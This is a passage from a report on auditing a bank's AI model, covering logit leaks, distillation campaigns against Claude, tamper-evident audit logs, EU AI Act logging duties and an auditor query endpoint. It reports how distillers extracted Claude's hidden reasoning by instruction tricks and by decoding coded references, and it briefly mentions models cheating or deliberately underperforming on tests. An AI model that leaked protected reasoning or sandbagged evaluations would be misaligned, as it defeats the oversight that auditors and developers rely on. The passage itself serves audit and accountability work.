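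Closing these leaks makes a useful check harder for auditors to run. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently and suggested that companies might choose to keep it. Each model's answers lie on a different sheet, so the sheet can identify the model. If the scores change but the sheet doesn't, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model; if both change, it has probably retrained the whole model. Customers could have used this to catch unannounced updates, but an auditor who wants to run the check now may have to ask for special access.

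For an auditor-facing API, the format of the reply matters more than the price of a query. The attack took far more queries through the public APIs of early 2024 than an audit would. An endpoint that returned every score would reveal the width after a few thousand queries, well within an audit's quota. If the endpoint instead returned only unbiased scores for a fixed list of 100 tokens, it could not reveal a width of several thousand however often the auditor called it, because 100 scores can vary in at most 100 independent ways. For a multiple-choice test, the auditor may need only the scores for A, B, C and D.

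Access to activations weakens this protection, because an auditor who sees both g and z can solve for the corresponding rows of W in unscrambled form.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor has little use for a single layer of a model, but it can copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, though their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling them.

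In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report added more campaigns. The last column of the table gives the size of each campaign as a number of 50,000-query audits, though the bank's fairness test needed only 4,000 queries.

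| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Equivalent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | 3 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 | 68 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | 260 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 8 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | 3,020 |
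| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one operation | 460 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one operation | 68 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given | 242 |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and it has an interest in them because it cites distillation as a reason for US export controls on chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports on an earlier letter to the US Senate, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Its later count, for May to July, is five times as high, so either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic missed much of it the first time.

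Other sources broadly support this account. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), name six companies that they say extracted billions of tokens from American models. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a memo to a congressional committee, accused DeepSeek of distillation.

An auditor with an endpoint for raw reasoning would directly get the material that many of the campaigns tried to extract. To make extraction harder, Claude's API returns a coded reference in place of the full reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba got around this with a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning into the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, to find out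 which worked.

### How much risk a vetted auditor adds

A dishonest auditor could perhaps collect a useful training set, even though an audit is much smaller than most of these campaigns. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have matched a 50,000-query audit in under half an hour. But the smallest campaign was only three times as large as such an audit, and Anthropic's own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns in its September report collected.

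The risk of giving an auditor access is better judged by what the auditor could get that a customer couldn't. Customers can already buy plain answers, and even companies that Anthropic refuses to serve obtained millions of them. Another 50,000 add very little, especially if they are about mortgages, because those companies' campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. A vetted auditor also works under its own name and a contract, whereas the proxy services behind the campaigns replace a banned account with a new one.

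Auditor access adds risk when it exposes what customers cannot buy, including raw reasoning, filter scores, activations and versions without safeguards. A company that cites distillation as its reason for a small quota of plain queries is protecting answers that competitors can get elsewhere. A large quota for plain answers and a smaller, closely monitored one for raw reasoning would match the risk better.

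Defences against distillation can also distort an audit's results. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. An auditor who sends 50,000 similar questions from a new account would look more suspicious than the average fraudulent account in the February report, which made fewer than 700 exchanges. If the company altered its replies, the auditor would be measuring the effects of the defence instead of the product's normal behaviour. The company should exempt the auditor's account from these changes and confirm this in writing.

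### The auditor's tests leak faster

Extracting a layer of a model takes thousands of queries or more, but a single run of a private 3,000-question test puts every question in the company's logs. The developer could then tune its next model to the test without any bad faith, because an engineer who collects last month's traffic for training may include the test questions by accident.

Some companies train models on users' conversations. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its customers' full conversations and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic also says SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, taken from apps and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges with Claude. These cases involved ordinary customers, but if an auditor reaches a model through such a service, its test could also be logged and sold.

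Auditors can hold back some test questions to check for leaks later. If a new version of the model does much better on the old questions than on held-back ones of similar difficulty, the old questions have probably leaked.

Software can help protect confidentiality, though it protects the company's more than the auditor's. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* says that the few outsiders who get access often receive more than they need to answer their question. It proposes that the auditor write the audit code using mock data. If the company approves the code, the code runs on the real system and the auditor receives only the answer. But the company may see the auditor's questions when it reviews the code.

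### Is confidentiality sometimes a pretext?

Companies sometimes give both commercial and safety reasons for keeping the same secret. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Carlini and colleagues quote, cites "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for withholding the model's size and architecture. A negotiator should ask which reason applies, because they call for different protection. Money can compensate for a commercial leak, and many commercial secrets lose their value with time. Carlini and colleagues published the widths of three older models because OpenAI had already retired them. Safety-sensitive secrets need stricter handling because payment cannot undo the harm from, for example, a published way around a filter.

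Raw reasoning belongs in both groups if Anthropic is right. The company says distilled models do not inherit the original's safeguards, and that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges barely mention these subjects. This conclusion serves Anthropic's interests and comes from its own research, but it is plausible because general reasoning helps with most tasks.

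Confidentiality can also be an excuse for avoiding scrutiny. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the secret seems to have had little value. In the same month, Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of about 4,096. They had measured between 4,600 and 4,650, but chose 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and errors would push the measurement up. They argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model, and Carlini's team saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer.

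OpenAI let the team run the attack and confirmed the result, even though nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, and only one worked at OpenAI. OpenAI restricted what they could publish but gave them the access they needed.

While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is often true of average behaviour, but an auditor could have discovered Facebook's extra weight for emoji reactions far more easily by reading the feed's ranking formula than by testing its output. Google had an obvious interest in keeping its code private, which makes its argument look like a pretext but does not prove that Google disbelieved it.

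An auditor can rarely prove a company's motives but can test the reason it gives. If a company says it fears that its filter thresholds will leak, it should be willing to let an auditor read them on its premises and take nothing away. If it still refuses, it has some other reason. That reason may be honest, such as the staff time that Charnock and colleagues count among the costs of wider access. Refusals to share training data deserve particular suspicion because disclosure could help copyright holders sue, and wanting to avoid a lawsuit is not a good reason to keep an auditor out.

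## Recording what the system did

BankGPT's audit log needs two kinds of entries. Request records describe what happened when a customer asked a question. Governance events describe what people decided about the system, such as who approved a release or waived a check. Investigating the mortgage complaint would have required both.

### The record of one request

| Field | What to record | What an auditor can find out |
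|---|---|---|
| Number and time | A consecutive number from the gateway; the time with its time zone | When it happened, and whether neighbouring records are missing |
| User | A random code; the list linking codes to accounts is stored elsewhere | Which requests came from the same person |
| Snapshot | Exact model version, server and serving software | Which system answered |
| System prompt and flags | Version numbers | Which instructions and features were live |
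| Sampling settings | Temperature (how varied the answers are), length limit, random seed | Whether a rerun is a fair comparison |
| Context | A hash (digital fingerprint) of everything the model read | Whether software dropped or added text |
| Retrieved documents | Identifier, version and passage number | Which policy the answer relied on |
| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, result, time | Which mortgage rate the catalogue returned |
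| Filter decisions | Filter version, score, threshold, action | Whether the filter or the model refused |
| Output | The text before and after filtering | What the customer read |
| Use of the answer | Accepted, edited, ignored or passed to staff | Whether the answer had any effect |

The last field is easy to forget because the serving stack has finished running by then. Ojewale and colleagues give a second hypothetical case, in which an assistant drafts doctors' notes and follow-up plans, and some patients then wait too long for follow-up after abnormal test results. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the hospital has to know how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unchanged, which only the medical records software can log.

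Text takes up most of a record. A question and answer totaling 600 words take about 3.6 kB, so allowing 6 kB per record leaves room for the identifiers, scores and a short tool result. At that size, a large service with 10 million requests a day would write 60 GB daily and about 11 TB in six months. Storing 11 TB costs roughly $220 a month at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte a month. A bank with 10,000 requests a day would write only about 11 GB in six months.

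Copying long texts into every record increases these figures. Five retrieved passages of 500 words each add about 15 kB per record, which brings the large service to 210 GB a day. Storing each version of a document or system prompt once and putting its identifier in the record takes less space, but this works only if nobody deletes the old versions. The catalogue of rates changes every morning, so the bank should copy the rate itself into the record.

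### Approvals, waivers and roll-outs

Ojewale and colleagues propose a common format for events. Each event has an identifier, a time, the system and the person or program responsible, an event type, and a field for details. Identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment connect the event to others. Two hashes and an optional signature protect it against later changes.

The log records three kinds of human decision. An approval authorizes something, such as using a dataset or showing the assistant to more customers. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for instance that the bank has a licence for its training data. Each entry includes who made the decision, the reason, the conditions, and links to evidence such as a test report.

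Suppose a manager approves BankGPT on Monday for mobile users in one region, and on Thursday an engineer turns it on for everyone. The feature-flag software logs the roll-out automatically. An auditor who lists all events for that deployment in order will see that no approval covered the wider release. If the manager adds an approval the following week, it will appear after the roll-out, provided that the log sets the time rather than the manager.

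Ojewale and colleagues also suggest stricter profiles for particular sectors. A profile might require an approval before every deployment, and a program could check each night that this rule was followed, without waiting for an auditor.

### Capturing, storing and using the events

Ojewale and colleagues propose an architecture with three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters send a structured event to the log when something happens, such as the end of a training run or a change in the serving configuration. People enter their decisions through a form. The store layer adds events to the end of the log and never edits earlier ones. In the use layer, auditors check that the log is intact, rebuild the history of a model or deployment, compare releases and export the relevant part. The system logs these exports too, so there is a record of who looked at what.

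The layers also help when evidence is spread across companies. BankGPT's provider may refuse to share its training records, but it could give the bank a signed reference to an event in its log, with the model version and a hash of the underlying file. If an auditor later sees the file under a separate agreement, they can use the hash to check whether it is the same file.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. One emitter attaches to a training script as a single extra component, and another sits in front of a web service. Managers enter the details of an approval, waiver or attestation through a command-line tool. All events go into one text file, and a checking function reports the position of the first entry that doesn't fit.

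This shows that the layers can work together with little change to existing code. The team calls the overhead modest but reports no measurements of speed or storage, and it leaves to future work any study of how auditors and developers use such logs. The web emitter would also have recorded too little for BankGPT's compliance team. It logs hashes of the request and reply, the response time, and optionally a short preview. The bank could use the hash to check whether a customer's copy of the answer matched exactly, but not to recover the answer if the customer had no copy. The emitter also has access only to what enters and leaves the web service, so it would miss the rate that the catalogue returned.

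Real projects also have trouble combining their records. Waltersdorfer and colleagues worked with a federal agency that used machine learning to extract information from environmental permits, and with companies that pooled health data for research. The agency's and companies' systems were written in several programming languages and stored evidence in formats ranging from tables to images. The agency's auditors had limited technical knowledge, so they needed ready-made queries, such as one to check whether a particular run had succeeded. Waltersdorfer and colleagues wanted a query interface that offered these and also let specialists write their own.

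### What agents add

An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, may call the model fifty times and use a dozen tools after a single request. Each step needs its own record, with a number identifying the whole task and a link to the step that caused it. If one agent gives work to another, the second agent's records should link back to the step that assigned the work. The log should also show whose credentials the agent used, what it had permission to do, and which actions a person approved. Actions such as sending an email or changing a customer's address have effects outside the agent's transcript, so the log should include the result reported by the email server or database alongside the agent's own account.

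An agent usually rereads everything so far at each step. If every step adds 2 kB, fifty steps take about 2.5 MB when the log stores the full context each time, but 100 kB when it stores only the new text. Storing only the new text creates a risk, because software often shortens or summarises an agent's history to save space. An auditor who joins the pieces together would then reconstruct a context that the model never read. The context hash listed in the table above would expose the difference. It would also have helped with the caching bug in Anthropic's programming tool, which removed the model's earlier reasoning.

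The agent should not have permission to write to or delete the log. A gateway outside the agent's working environment can record model and tool calls, but it will miss any actions that bypass it.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, provides useful terms for describing when a person steps in. It defines the engagement, disengagement and transfer of control, where control means the ability to correct what a system is doing. If an agent makes a harmful payment two seconds after an employee takes over, an investigator needs to know who was in control at that moment. The investigator can only determine this if the clocks on the two machines agree closely enough.

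### How far existing tools go

Companies can already buy or download some of this. OpenAI's Audit Logs API records administrative events in a customer's account, such as new API keys, failed logins and changes to users' permissions, but not prompts or answers. For ChatGPT Enterprise, a separate compliance interface lets the customer's software retrieve conversations and files, and Anthropic introduced a similar interface for its enterprise customers in August 2025. An employer can use these interfaces to see what its staff asked an assistant, but they were not designed to show an outside auditor how a router or filter handled each request. The bank reaches its model through an API and runs its own application, so it has to record the prompts, tool results and feature flags itself.

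OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI. They cover the model a program requested, the model that generated the response, sampling settings, token counts, conversations, agents and tool calls. Designers who use them don't have to invent field names, and records from different vendors are easier to combine. Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional, and the conventions advise against doing so by default. The conventions have no standard event for a manager's approval, and using them does not make tampering with records detectable.

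Monitoring also has a different purpose from auditing. Engineers who want to know why a service is slow can keep one trace in a hundred and delete it after two weeks. Investigating a customer's complaint requires the trace of one particular request, and under that policy there is a 99% chance that it wasn't kept. A company can use the same emitters for both purposes, but its audit records need a separate path without sampling.

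### How a hash chain exposes changes

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can change past entries without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such changes harder to hide. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any data into a 32-byte value, and changing a single character produces a completely different value. Nobody has publicly shown how to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

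Call the records r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the hash function H. The log computes

h₁ = H(start, r₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

where "start" is a fixed word. The log stores each hash with its record, along with the hash before it. Suppose someone at the bank later edits r₂ so that the assistant appears to have recommended a safer mortgage. An auditor who recalculates h₂ gets a new value, which does not match the one stored with r₂. If the employee replaces that value too, it no longer matches the earlier hash stored with r₃. Deleting r₂ breaks the chain at the same place.

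But the employee could recalculate every hash from r₂ to the end, which takes about two minutes for a day's 60 GB at 500 MB per second. Cutting off the last hour of the log is even easier, because what remains is a valid shorter chain. As Ojewale and colleagues write, auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but only if the auditors have a recent hash that the company could not have changed. The paper's Python version doesn't provide one, although its architecture allows for signatures and for outside services that record hashes with a time.

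The simplest remedy is to send the latest hash to the auditor every day. Six months of daily hashes take less than 6 kB and reveal nothing useful about the conversations. Once the auditor has Tuesday's hash, the company can no longer change Tuesday's records unnoticed. It could still alter a record on Tuesday before sending the hash, so a company that expects disputes should send one every hour or every few minutes.

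### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

To check one conversation in a chain, an auditor has to replay the chain from that conversation to the next trusted hash. With one trusted hash a day, that means processing about 30 GB of other people's conversations on average. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

With eight records, the log computes the hash of each one, L₁ to L₈. It then hashes L₁ and L₂ together to get L₁₂, L₃ and L₄ to get L₃₄, and so on. It hashes the four resulting values in pairs to get L₁₂₃₄ and L₅₆₇₈, then hashes those two together to get a single value, the root. The company sends the root to the auditor.

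To prove later that r₃ was in the log, the company gives the auditor r₃ and three hashes: L₄, L₁₂ and L₅₆₇₈. The auditor computes

L₃ = H(r₃)

L₃₄ = H(L₃, L₄)

L₁₂₃₄ = H(L₁₂, L₃₄)

root = H(L₁₂₃₄, L₅₆₇₈)

and compares the result with the root received earlier. If someone has changed r₃, the two will differ. The auditor never sees the other seven records.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Starting from one record, 23 doublings give about 8.4 million records and 24 give about 16.8 million, so a proof for one of 10 million records needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. If a single tree held all 1.83 billion records from six months, a proof would need 31 hashes, just under 1 kB.

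The same structure can prove that the log has only grown. An auditor can use a few dozen hashes to check that yesterday's tree is the beginning of today's. Web browsers already rely on this method through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates identifying websites. Anyone can check that a log has not removed a certificate.

A dishonest company could still keep two trees and show one to its auditor and the other to a regulator. Each tree would look consistent by itself, so the auditor and regulator have to compare roots, or the company has to publish its roots where everyone sees the same value.

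### Records that nobody wrote

Neither structure can detect a request that never reached the log, because its absence leaves no gap in the chain or tree. Nor can either detect an entry that was false when it was written. For example, if the software copies the model version from a configuration file while the server is running a different one, the log will contain the wrong version.

Numbering requests can reveal some missing log records. The gateway gives each request the next number before passing it on, so a gap in the logged numbers means that a record was lost. A component other than the logger has to assign the numbers, because a faulty logger that also numbered the requests could skip one without leaving a gap.

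Bills offer a more independent check on the log. BankGPT's provider charges for every token, so the bank can compare the invoice with the total number of tokens in its own log. If the invoice covers 2% more tokens than the log, some calls went unrecorded or the records are wrong. The provider has reason to count carefully, because undercounting loses it money and overcounting annoys customers. A developer that uses its own model internally has no invoice, but it can compare the log with how long its processors were busy.

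The totals in the logs and the bill never match exactly, because programs retry failed calls and discounts for repeated text complicate the bill. If the auditor accepts a difference of 0.01%, a service with 10 million daily requests can lose 1,000 records a day without anyone asking about them. Someone could easily hide a few conversations within that margin.

Auditors can also test for gaps in the log by sending their own requests and later asking for proof that each one was recorded. If the log omits 1% of requests at random, 300 test requests have a 95% chance of revealing at least one omission. The test requests have to look like ordinary traffic. This method will not find omissions on a server the auditor cannot reach.

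CEN-CENELEC's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the documentation to specify how a system handles failures, such as when the memory for logs is overloaded. When logging fails, the designer can let the assistant continue without a record or make it stop. The bank's assistant could reasonably store records locally for a few minutes, then stop giving personal advice but keep answering questions about opening hours. It should also log the interruption as an event, so that the auditor can tell a known failure from a suspicious gap.

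### Permanent logs and the right to deletion

A good audit log is complete and permanent, which puts users' privacy at risk. Replacing each name with a random code helps only a little, because the bank can still link the code to a person, and people write their names, salaries and illnesses into their questions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases demand that a company delete their personal data, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. But an auditor needs every record to replay a hash chain, so the check fails if the company has deleted one.

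The usual answer is to store the text separately from the proof. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the audit trail contain hashes and redacted summaries and point to fuller logs with stricter access controls. The fuller logs can then be deleted sooner than the trail. For the large service, the hashes alone take up 320 MB a day, or 59 GB over six months.

A plain hash can give away a short or predictable text, however. If a record contains only a customer's income to the nearest hundred dollars, someone who knows the format can hash all 2,000 possibilities up to $200,000 and see which one matches. The log should therefore use a commitment:

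c = H(s, r)

Here s is a long random number, called a salt, r is the record, and c is the value computed from them. The company stores c in the permanent log, and s and r together in the deletable one. While s and r exist, the company can show that they produce c. After it deletes both, nobody can work out r from c by guessing.

Alternatively, the company can encrypt each user's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the user asks for deletion. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable, as long as no backup contains the key. France's data protection authority, writing about blockchains in 2018, said that methods like these come close to the effect of deletion without strictly being deletion. A company should therefore get legal advice before relying on them.

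When a record is deleted, the auditor loses evidence but still sees that the record existed. The log can also record the date and reason for each deletion. If a company normally deletes a few dozen records a day and deletes 4,000 in the week after an accident, the auditor will know to ask about them.

Commitments could also reduce the conflict with zero-retention contracts. The provider could return a signed commitment with each reply and store only the commitment, while the customer stores the text and the salt. The customer could later prove what the model had answered without the provider having kept the conversation. The contract would have to allow this, because a strict reading of "no retention" might prohibit storing even a hash.

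How long to keep the text depends more on privacy than on cost. A mortgage can run for 25 years, and a customer may not discover bad advice until a fixed-rate period ends. Six years of full records from the large service would fill about 131 TB and cost roughly $2,600 a month at the price above. During those six years, thieves could steal the conversations or a court could demand them.

### When a court wants the logs

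The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and ChatGPT's logs became evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

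OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, with some exceptions. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in January 2026. The judges considered conversations relevant even if ChatGPT had not reproduced any articles in them, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people normally use the product.

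A court can therefore override a retention period. A company that deletes data by destroying keys may have to stop doing so for everyone if it receives a similar order. Customers with zero retention were safest. Auditors can also cite the case as a precedent in negotiations, because a large random sample without names was enough for a court to study typical use. An auditor who wants to estimate the rate of harmful answers needs far fewer than 20 million conversations. Removing account details does not make such a sample anonymous, since the text can still identify its author.

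### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I covers AI in products subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. An assistant that only explains mortgages is probably not high-risk. But BankGPT can also estimate what a customer can afford, and if loan officers used that estimate in their decisions, the bank would find it harder to argue that the duties do not apply.

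According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be designed so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help providers and deployers monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not require logs to be tamper-evident.

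activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system according to its instructions. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control, so the bank would not be responsible for keeping filter scores stored on its model provider's servers.

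The six-month minimum would have been too short for a complaint that arrived in the seventh month. A retention policy also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the logs. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question, or that someone knows how to retrieve the records. A company can test retrieval by picking a request from five months ago and timing how long its staff take to find the record.

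These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for products under Annex I to August 2, 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on July 27, six days before the original Annex III date.

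A system already on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A company might therefore hurry to launch before December 2027, but it would then need good records of its updates to show that none was significant.

### The logging standards

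Two standards give companies more detail than Article 12 does. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard for logging in AI systems. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and relates it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that CEN-CENELEC circulated in November 2025 tells designers to choose which events to log according to risk. The triggers it lists include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, signs of bias, changes in a model's performance over time, and human intervention. A system may log more often than usual during a cyberattack. The company has to explain in its technical documentation how it chose the events and how accurate its timestamps are. The draft also has a section on third-party access.

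Its introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of the European standard, therefore has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. Auditors also need a version history of the list of logged events, because a sudden fall in filter alarms could mean that the assistant has become safer or that an engineer has stopped logging them.

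*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European standard was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that publication is complete or close, although StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists a final draft. The catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 gives a publication date of June 14, 2027. If that date holds, companies will have the finished text less than six months before the first legal deadline, so those designing a log now have to work from the drafts.

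## Designing the endpoint that auditors query

BankGPT's log covers only the questions customers have asked, so an auditor who wants to know how the assistant would answer other questions has to send them. The app or the public API is enough for some of this testing, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a released product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that rate limits may keep evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. The product may also change during the test. An endpoint for auditors should therefore let them see and adjust settings that customers can't.

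| Control | Test it makes possible | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot | Comparing answers from the first and last day; repeating the test next year | The result mixes two versions and describes neither |
| System prompt: live, none or the auditor's own | Finding out whether a rule comes from the prompt or the model | The auditor tests a bare model that no customer uses |
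| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Measuring what customers get, then the best the model can do | Answers that some customers see never appear in the test |
| Repeated sampling | Measuring how often one question goes wrong | One lucky answer passes for normal behaviour |
| Raw chain of thought | Noticing that a model cheats or holds back | Deliberate failure looks like inability |
| Log-probabilities of chosen tokens | Measuring rare short answers with few queries | The quota runs out before the rare answer turns up |
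| Filters: on, report only or off | Telling a filter's refusal from the model's | The auditor credits the model with the filter's work |
| Variant trained without refusals | Measuring abilities that refusals hide | "Won't" looks like "can't" |
| Tools: recorded, simulated or live | Testing the assistant as an agent | The test understates its abilities or reaches real systems |
| Batch quota | Estimating rates precisely enough to decide a claim | "No failures found" means very little |
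| Separate credentials | Giving each tester only the permissions they need | Abuse detection bans the auditor in the middle of a test |

### A sample request

An auditor of BankGPT might send this:

```json
{
  "snapshot": "bankgpt-2026-11-03",
  "variant": "production",
  "system_prompt": "live",
  "input": "My income varies from month to month. Should I take a variable-rate mortgage? Start with yes or no.",
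  "samples": 20,
  "use_cache": false,
  "temperature": 1.0,
  "filters": "report_only",
  "tools": "recorded",
  "return": ["reasoning", "filter_scores"],
  "logprobs_for": ["Yes", "No"]
}
```

The reply, cut to the first of the 20 answers, could look like this:

```json
{
  "served": {
    "snapshot": "bankgpt-2026-11-03",
    "system_prompt": "v41",
    "filter": "f12"
  },
  "answers": [{
    "log_number": 48210377,
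    "reasoning": "The income is irregular, so a rate rise could ...",
    "text": "No. With a fixed rate, your payments would ...",
    "logprobs": {"Yes": -3.51, "No": -0.03},
    "filter_score": 0.62,
    "would_block": true
  }],
  "quota_left": 49980
}
```

In report-only mode, the filter scores every answer but blocks none. With blocking on, a real customer would have read an apology instead of this harmless answer. The log-probability of −3.51 means that, after this reasoning, the model had about a 3% chance of starting its answer with "Yes". The log number lets the auditor ask later for proof that the log contains the request. The serving software has to fill in the "served" fields from what is running, rather than copy them from the request.

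Filters that change results without the auditor's knowledge are among the most common faults of an audit endpoint. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a hidden filter replaces 60% of those answers with a polite refusal. The auditor measures 0.4%, which is accurate for the bank's customers today but understates the rate for the model itself, which the provider may also sell to companies that don't use the filter. Report-only mode, in which the filter records what it would have blocked but lets the answer through, gives both figures from the same queries. The auditor should still run some queries with the filters fully on, because a product may respond to a block in other ways, such as by asking the model to try again.

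### Keeping the system still

A snapshot should fix the system prompt, the filters, the tool definitions and the serving software as well as the weights, because the company might otherwise update any of them during the audit. If the failure rate is 1% in the first week and an update raises it to 3% in the second, an auditor who splits the queries evenly between the two weeks will report 2%, which was not the rate in either week.

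Outside evaluators often start testing a model while it is still in training. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. Early checkpoints give evaluators more time, but they need the final versions to check whether their findings still apply. Charnock and colleagues also want access to continue after a newer model replaces the tested one, so that others can repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that replication may require a near-identical model version and full documentation of the original procedure, and that this is often hard to achieve.

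Pinning can fail by accident. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded state. For example, they may have stored its weights at lower precision or changed a setting, and total scores may not show the difference. The network advises evaluators to run a small set of questions first and investigate if the results differ substantially from the developer's published scores. An auditor can also send the same 50 prompts every morning. Their log-probabilities should barely change from day to day, so a large change suggests that someone has changed the model or the text it reads.

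Sampling settings can hide failures too. At temperature 0 the model takes the likeliest token each time, so an answer that 3% of customers get at the live setting may never appear in the test. The endpoint should offer the live settings by default and let the auditor change them. The same should apply to reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, because more effort generally improves performance. Auditors should use the live level to learn what customers see and the highest level to look for dangerous abilities.

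The endpoint should also bypass any cache of saved answers. Otherwise an auditor who asks the same question 500 times may get the same saved answer each time and wrongly conclude that the assistant is consistent.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks of a change in the system. They want continuous automated monitoring of an API's behaviour and configuration after the audit ends. The bank could leave the auditor a small monthly query quota on the live version, enough to rerun a few hundred questions after each update.

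### Switching safeguards off

Filters and refusals make it hard to learn what a system would do without them. Suppose a product has three independent filters, each of which lets through a tenth of a tester's attempts. With all three on, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so the tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. If the tester can test each filter alone, 29 attempts per filter give the same chance. Real filters tend to miss some of the same things, so the reduction would be smaller, but the tester would still learn which filter is weak.

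*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the ability to turn safeguards on and off among the things evaluators need, along with fine-tuning access and enough time. By 2025, two companies were giving UK AISI much of this.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests, begun that May, of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" models, which answer all requests, including harmful ones. It could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI disabled selected safeguards and turned off the system that bans accounts.

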